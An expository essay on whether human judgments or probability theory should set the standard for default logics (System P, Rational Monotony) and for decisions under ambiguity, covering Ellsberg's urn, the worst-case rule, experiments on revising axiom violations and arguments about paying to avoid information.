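Probability theory is the obvious standard for testing the logic's inference rules. We can take "if A, normally B" to mean that B is highly probable given A, then check whether a rule ever leads from highly probable premises to an improbable conclusion. Kraus and colleagues note that the philosopher Ernest Adams had already studied System P, under another description, as part of a probabilistic theory of conditionals.

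The And rule shows how this works. If at most 1% of lawyers lack a large income and at most 1% dye their hair red, then at most 2% do either, so at least 98% have a large income and do not dye their hair red. Premises that are each 99.5% certain are enough to make the conclusion 99% certain. For each rule of System P, however certain the conclusion needs to be, premises that are certain enough will guarantee it. This is mathematically proven, so a survey of lawyers or students could not refute it.

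Rational Monotony does not have the property. Suppose that "normally" means at least 99% of the time. Of 1,000 lawyers, 990 have large incomes and 20 speak Italian, including all ten who don't have large incomes. Lawyers then normally have large incomes, but it is not true that they normally don't speak Italian, because only 98% don't. Rational Monotony implies that Italian-speaking lawyers normally have large incomes, but only half of them do. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because one can always construct a similar example.

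Lehmann and Magidor showed that a different kind of probability supports the rule, one that uses "non-standard" numbers. These include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. If exceptions to a default rule are infinitesimally rare and Italian speakers are not, then the exceptions are infinitesimally rare even among Italian speakers. Lehmann and Magidor call this result a "strong justification" for the relations that obey Rational Monotony. The result also weakens Da Silva Neves and colleagues' conclusion that the students' agreement with Rational Monotony counted against Adams's logic as a description of human reasoning. Their agreement may count against Adams's logic, but it does not count against every probabilistic account.

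So an independent standard does exist, provided that "normally" means "with very high probability". Most everyday rules have too many exceptions for that. If "normally" means "at least 90% of the time", three of System P's rules can fail:

- And: of 100 lawyers, 90 are rich and 90 have undyed hair, but only 80 are both.
- Cautious Monotony: of the 90 rich lawyers, the same 80 have undyed hair, which is 89%.
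- Or: 100 people have flu and 100 have a cold, and 90 in each group cough. If the same 90 people are in both groups, there are 110 people in all, and only 82% of them cough.

These shortfalls are small, but they grow with repeated use. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket normally loses. By applying the And rule repeatedly, one could conclude that normally all the tickets lose, which never happens.

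It therefore matters what people mean by "normally," and human data can answer that question. The meaning may not be a simple percentage. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that most Canadians are right-handed, yet "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, while "ducks lay eggs" sounds true although only some ducks do. Such data could show that a logic misrepresents the default rules people express in ordinary language, but not whether a rule such as And is valid for statements of high probability.

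### Choosing a logic for a purpose

In *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, Wheeler (2008) rejects the idea that any logic prescribes how people should think in general. He compares logic with arithmetic. Two drops of water can merge into one, and two rabbits can breed and become more than two, but neither example refutes arithmetic. They show only that addition is the wrong way to represent what happens to drops and rabbits. Similarly, whether a logic suits a problem depends on the problem's structure and on what the user wants to do with the result.

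Wheeler uses this argument against researchers who treat System P as a minimum that all default inference must meet. He notes that classical statistical inference is nonmonotonic, because new data can overturn its conclusions, but that there are good reasons to think it violates the rules And, Or and Cautious Monotony. Statisticians can rationally accept each of many conclusions at a 5% error rate while doubting that all of them are true. Weaker logics can represent such inferences more accurately, though Wheeler concedes that on their own they are too weak to be much use for drawing conclusions.

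His argument does not address Pelletier and Elio directly, but it suggests where their proposal is right. If engineers want a program to work out what a person means by "the drills are normally in the cabinet", or to predict what that person will conclude, people's answers are the right data, just as people's ratings are the right data on what "metallic container" means. If they want the program to find the drill, they need data on where drills turn out to be. A program that copied the students' answers would pick up their useful sensitivity to shared causes, but it might also pick up their habit of counting nonexistent routes.

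Pelletier and Elio could reply that a program has to act on default rules for which nobody has statistics. This is a fair point about practice, and human judgment may then be the best evidence available about where the drill is. But that judgment doesn't define the correct answer, since someone can still open the cabinet and look.

### Recent tests with language models

Researchers have recently used the benchmark problems to test language models. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the heavy blocks, Tweety and the Quakers. Several leading models handled many patterns well, but results varied widely. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11% among models that had scored above 75%. Most models either treated rules such as "birds fly" as having no exceptions or failed to distinguish default inferences from deductive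 ones. *DERELAB* (2026) turns Lifschitz's problems into conversations that introduce new facts one at a time, including some that break the chain of reasoning.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against expert judgments instead of human data, and they state that they take no position on whether the patterns are norms. They also note that people often resist applying a default rule to something that has already broken another one, as the students did on Lifschitz's third problem. A model that did the same would score lower, even where an object that breaks one rule is more likely to break the other.

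## Using people's bets on unknown odds to question the probability norm

Probability theory could be the standard for judging default logics, but researchers have also used people's choices to question probability theory. The best-known example is a bet on the color of a ball, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

The statistician Leonard Savage had published the theory in 1954. He listed axioms for choosing under uncertainty and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if she gave each event a single probability and then took the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Because the axioms are about choices and do not mention probability, they seemed to show that a reasonable person must act on probabilities even when nobody knows the odds.

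### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. Then you choose between a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow and one that pays $100 on black or yellow.

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. The table shows how many of the 90 balls would win each bet, depending on how many are black.

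| Bet | 20 black balls | 30 black balls | 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Red or yellow | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With 20 black balls, the better bets are red and "red or yellow". With 40, they are black and "black or yellow". With 30, both pairs are tied. No number of black balls makes the popular pair of choices best, and neither does any probability assignment. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). The second choice requires

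P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first requirement. The contradiction holds however much you value $100, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

The choices break Savage's second postulate, the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in a case where both pay the same. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pair pay $100. If the ball is not yellow, the bets in the second pair pay the same as the corresponding bets in the first. Someone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". A smaller group breaks the principle the other way, preferring black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

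People prefer the two bets with known odds. Ellsberg called the problem with the other bets "ambiguity", which depends on how much information people have about the probabilities, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Ambiguity can outweigh a small difference in likelihood, not just break ties. Ellsberg found that many people still prefer to bet on red rather than yellow after someone takes one red ball out of the urn, even though red is then slightly less likely than yellow if the other 60 balls are split evenly.

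### Choices that survive reflection

Defenders of the axioms saw them as principles that people want to follow but sometimes break, so someone who noticed their own violation should correct it as a mistake. Savage had done this himself when the French economist Maurice Allais caught him breaking the sure-thing principle in a problem with known odds. He changed his answer and wrote that he had corrected an error.

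Ellsberg therefore asked people to reconsider their bets in light of the axioms. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, had obeyed the axioms from the start. Others broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them but felt guilty. Some people who had felt committed to the axioms decided, sometimes with dismay, to keep the choices that violated them. Savage was one of them, and Ellsberg admitted that he had been "reluctant to try him again".

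If people keep a choice after seeing which principle it breaks, carelessness is no longer a good explanation, and they may be following a different principle. But Ellsberg gathered these responses informally and gave no counts, and many of the people he named were specialists. He declined to judge whether the choices were foolish and argued only that nobody should dismiss them as irrational without further argument. He was right to be cautious, since people can also hold on to the gambler's fallacy after reflection.

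### The worst-case rule

Ellsberg suggested a principle that people might be following. A person has a best estimate of the probabilities, but also a set of other probabilities that she can't confidently rule out. She gives each option the value

c × (expected payoff on her best estimate) + (1 − c) × (worst expected payoff in the set)

where c, between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the estimate. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a simpler rule that drops the best estimate. In the notation of Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, who criticize the rule but call it the most popular of its kind, the value of a bet f is

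V(f) = min over P in C of the expected payoff of f under P

C is the set of probabilities the person considers possible. For each bet, she finds the lowest expected payoff under any member of C, then chooses the bet for which this is highest. If C has only one member, this is the ordinary rule of maximizing expected payoff.

In Ellsberg's urn, C might contain every mix from 0 to 60 black balls. The worst case for a bet on black is that there are no black balls, and the worst case for a bet on "red or yellow" is that there are no yellow balls, which leaves only the 30 red ones. The table gives the chance of winning if the 60 balls are split evenly, the chance in the worst case, and the value under Ellsberg's rule for two levels of confidence.

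| Bet | Even split | Worst chance | Ellsberg's rule, c = 1/4 | Ellsberg's rule, c = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both rules favor red and "black or yellow", as most people do. A belief function that assigned 2/3 to "black or yellow" without dividing it between the two colors would give the same values as the worst chances.

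The rule uses a different worst-case urn for each bet, one with no black balls for the bet on black and one with 60 for the bet on "red or yellow", so someone who follows it doesn't simply believe the worst. Ellsberg described such a person as conservative rather than pessimistic. An advocate of Savage's axioms would reply that the best estimate already takes bad possibilities into account, so the rule counts them twice.

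We also can't tell from the choices what C contains. If a person considers only urns with 20 to 40 black balls, the fewest winning balls are 20 for black and 50 for "red or yellow", and she makes the same choices. Being able to vary C helps the rule fit people's bets, but it also makes a good fit weaker evidence for the rule.

### Arguing with people about the axioms

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested Ellsberg's claim about reflection more formally. They gave 29 people problems like Ellsberg's and Allais's, showed them arguments for and against the axiom, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers, and most continued to reject the axiom. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people is a small sample.

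In 2023, researchers at the University of Osnabrück published a repeat of part of this experiment with 147 people and real payments. They used an Allais problem, in which people know all the odds. In each choice, people picked between a safer and a riskier lottery with 100 tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both. According to the sure-thing principle, changing that shared payment should not change anyone's choice. Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer lottery when the shared payment is good and the riskier one when it is zero.

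At first, 60 people broke the principle and 87 obeyed it. Each person then read an argument against what they had done. Afterward, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying the principle and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The number of violations therefore rose only from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched. Only 28 people, or 19%, broke the principle both times.

These results support Slovic and Tversky's conclusion about the group, but they are weak evidence that individuals have firmly rejected the axiom. Many people seem to have been persuaded by whichever argument they read. We also can't tell how many would have switched if they had chosen again without reading an argument, because everyone read one between the two rounds. But one result suggests that the arguments made people's choices more deliberate. Before reading them, people violated the axiom about equally often in Allais's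 direction and in the opposite one, which nobody had defended. Afterward, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction.

### Letting people choose their own axioms

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested six axioms without arguing with participants. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, the axioms as diagrams with colored circles. Participants could have choices between lotteries made for them according to an axiom or make the choices themselves, and one of their decisions determined their pay. They then chose among lotteries that earlier studies had used to produce violations. Whenever participants broke an axiom they had selected, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

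The axioms were:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B.
- Dominance: choose a lottery that gives you a better chance of exceeding any given prize.
- Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- Independence: if you choose A over B, keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change your choice.
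- Consistency: if you choose A over B once, always do so.

| Axiom | Participants who selected it | Violations shown to them | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
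| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Overall, when participants' lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices 47% of the time and dropped the axiom 13% of the time. To check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 10% of participants selected these opposite rules. When those participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they dropped the rule 35% of the time and changed their choices 20% of the time.

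This is good evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is weaker for the two axioms most closely related to the sure-thing principle. Branch independence, the nearest equivalent for known odds, produced only 22 conflicts. For independence, people left the conflict unresolved more often than they changed their choices.

A follow-up study with 500 people online tested independence alone, and 75% selected it, compared with 25% for its opposite. When their choices conflicted with independence, people changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped independence 24% of the time. The figures for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31% and 22%. So people's willingness to revise their choices in this study doesn't support independence, because they were just as willing to revise them to fit a rule that makes no sense. The difference in how many people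 selected each rule is better evidence.

None of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six axioms was about unknown odds. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can accept all six, because with known odds her set C has a single member and she maximizes expected payoff. Their results therefore give some reason to think that people who make Allais's choices are often mistaken, but leave open whether the same is true of people who prefer red and "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn. An experiment could test this by asking people whether they want their choices made according to the sure-thing principle when the odds are unknown, then showing them their own bets on the urn.

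### Rational belief without a single probability

Some theorists defend these choices without relying on how many people make them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that choosing a prior probability without any information is arbitrary, so admitting that one lacks the information is more rational than pretending to have it. They think rationality requires a compromise between internal coherence, which the axioms demand, and justification, which an arbitrary prior lacks.

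In *Rationality of belief* (2012), the same three theorists conclude that the Bayesian approach is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief. One of their examples against sufficiency is a student who is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. Most people would call him deluded, yet he may obey all of Savage's axioms and update by Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

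The example shows that the axioms allow unreasonable beliefs, but not that a reasonable person may break the axioms. That claim depends on the argument about arbitrary priors. Ellsberg's urn is a fairly weak case for that argument, because nothing you know about the urn favors black over yellow, so an even split is a natural estimate. The argument is stronger when there is no such symmetry, as with the results of a research project or the performance of a new president, two of Ellsberg's other examples.

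The symmetry of the urn also makes the ambiguity easy to remove if you may choose your own color. Toss a coin, then bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn contains n black balls, your chance of winning is

1/2 × n/90 + 1/2 × (60 − n)/90 = 1/3

This equals the chance of drawing a red ball, whatever n is. A person who can toss the coin has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. Ellsberg knew that people could randomize this way, and noted that they could never choose the color freely in his own questions.

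### Paying not to know

The main objection to the worst-case rule concerns what happens when new information arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd.

Suppose a woman will win $100 if the ball is yellow, and can also choose either red or black as a second winning color. If she follows the worst-case rule and values every dollar equally, she picks black, because "black or yellow" guarantees an expected payoff of at least $67, compared with $33 for "red or yellow".

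Now suppose that before she chooses, someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet. If it isn't, the ball is one of the 30 red or n black ones, and the chance that it is red is 30 / (30 + n). She still considers every n from 0 to 60 possible, so the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is now better for red (1/3) than for black (0), so she picks red.

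The information has made her reverse her plan, so she will end up with "red or yellow", which she had valued at $33, instead of "black or yellow", which she had valued at $67. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. A Bayesian with a single probability assignment would never pay to avoid information in this way, because she could always ignore it and make the choice she had planned.

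If the woman doesn't foresee her change of mind, she can lose money whatever color the ball is. Someone could offer her a choice between "red or yellow" for free and, for $1, the right to choose red or black after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She pays the dollar because she intends to choose black, but then chooses red. She has paid $1 for a bet she could have had for free.

She could avoid both problems by sticking to her original plan and choosing black. But if yellow paid nothing, she would plan to bet on red and, on hearing that the ball isn't yellow, stick to that plan too. Her information and the remaining payoffs are the same in both situations, so her choice depends entirely on a prize for yellow that she can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision. If she had been offered the prize for yellow at $30, she would have bought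 it and then chosen black, but at $40 she would have declined it and then chosen red.

One proposed solution is to change how she updates her beliefs. When yellow pays $100 and she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she could rule out every urn with fewer than 16 black balls. The worst chance for black would be 16/46, or 35%, just above the worst chance for red, 33%, so she would keep to her plan. But hearing that the ball isn't yellow doesn't rule out urns with few black balls and many yellow ones, though it may make them less likely. And she would have no reason to exclude the same urns when yellow pays nothing.

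*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a reply from 2009, argues that many of these arguments don't apply to several newer models of ambiguity. It also objects to the focus on Ellsberg's examples because it considers them a poor setting for understanding why reasonable people might take ambiguity into account. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods don't answer basic questions such as what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

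A single prior can be hard to justify without information, but a set of priors causes problems once information arrives. The calculations above are a strong objection to using the worst-case rule for a series of decisions. They are a much weaker objection to using it for a single bet when nobody will learn anything before the draw.

### Suspicion and arithmetic

If the worst-case rule has such odd results, we need to explain why Ellsberg's choices are so common. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit of caution that is sensible in everyday life but serves no purpose in an experiment with a sealed urn. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds. A used-car buyer, for example, has good reason to worry about what the seller knows.

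If participants suspect that the experimenter can fill the urn after they bet, their choices may not break the sure-thing principle. In their view, the number of black balls would depend on which bet they chose, so the table of winning balls would be a mistranslation of the task. Researchers could check for this mistake by sealing the urn in public and letting participants choose their own colors.

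A 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy provides some evidence that weak arithmetic partly explains why people avoid ambiguous bets. He also tested how people value compound lotteries, in which one random draw sets the odds of another. For instance, an experimenter might pick a number from 0 to 10 at random, put that many red balls in an urn, and add black balls to make ten. The chance of drawing red is exactly 50%, as it is from an urn with five of each. Al-Najjar and Weinstein report that 96% of the people who treated compound lotteries correctly were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were averse to it.

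Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this to mean that aversion to ambiguity is a mistake made by people who can't multiply probabilities. But people who can do the arithmetic might still dislike a lottery with two stages. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach participants to calculate the odds and see whether their aversion to ambiguity disappears.

### Which facts could change the norm

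Psychological experiments can show how often people prefer to bet on red and on "black or yellow", whether they keep these choices after hearing objections, and whether they suspect a trick. Algebra shows that no single probability assignment fits the choices and that someone following the worst-case rule may pay to avoid information, so no survey could overturn either result. The experiments on revising choices did not address the philosophical question of whether a belief needs justification as well as coherence.

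People's choices had an important influence on theory. Ellsberg's examples prompted decades of work on alternatives to Savage's axioms, including the worst-case rule. But Gilboa and his colleagues' argument about arbitrary priors and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's calculations would be just as good no matter how many people obeyed the sure-thing principle.

One part of the dispute does depend on data. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a definition from a 2001 book by Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone analyzes it for her without giving her new information. They expect people who make Ellsberg's choices to be embarrassed when they learn that those choices can lead them to pay to remain ignorant. They cite no experiment that tested this, and the studies by Slovic and Tversky and by Nielsen and Rehbeck did not include a case of paying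 to remain ignorant.

Researchers could show people the example of the woman and the yellow ball, then ask whether they want to change their original bets. If most did, Ellsberg's choices would often be irrational by this definition. If most did not, Al-Najjar and Weinstein would have to accept those people's choices as rational or give up the definition. They could still argue that nobody should pay to avoid useful information, but they could not use people's regret to support that principle.
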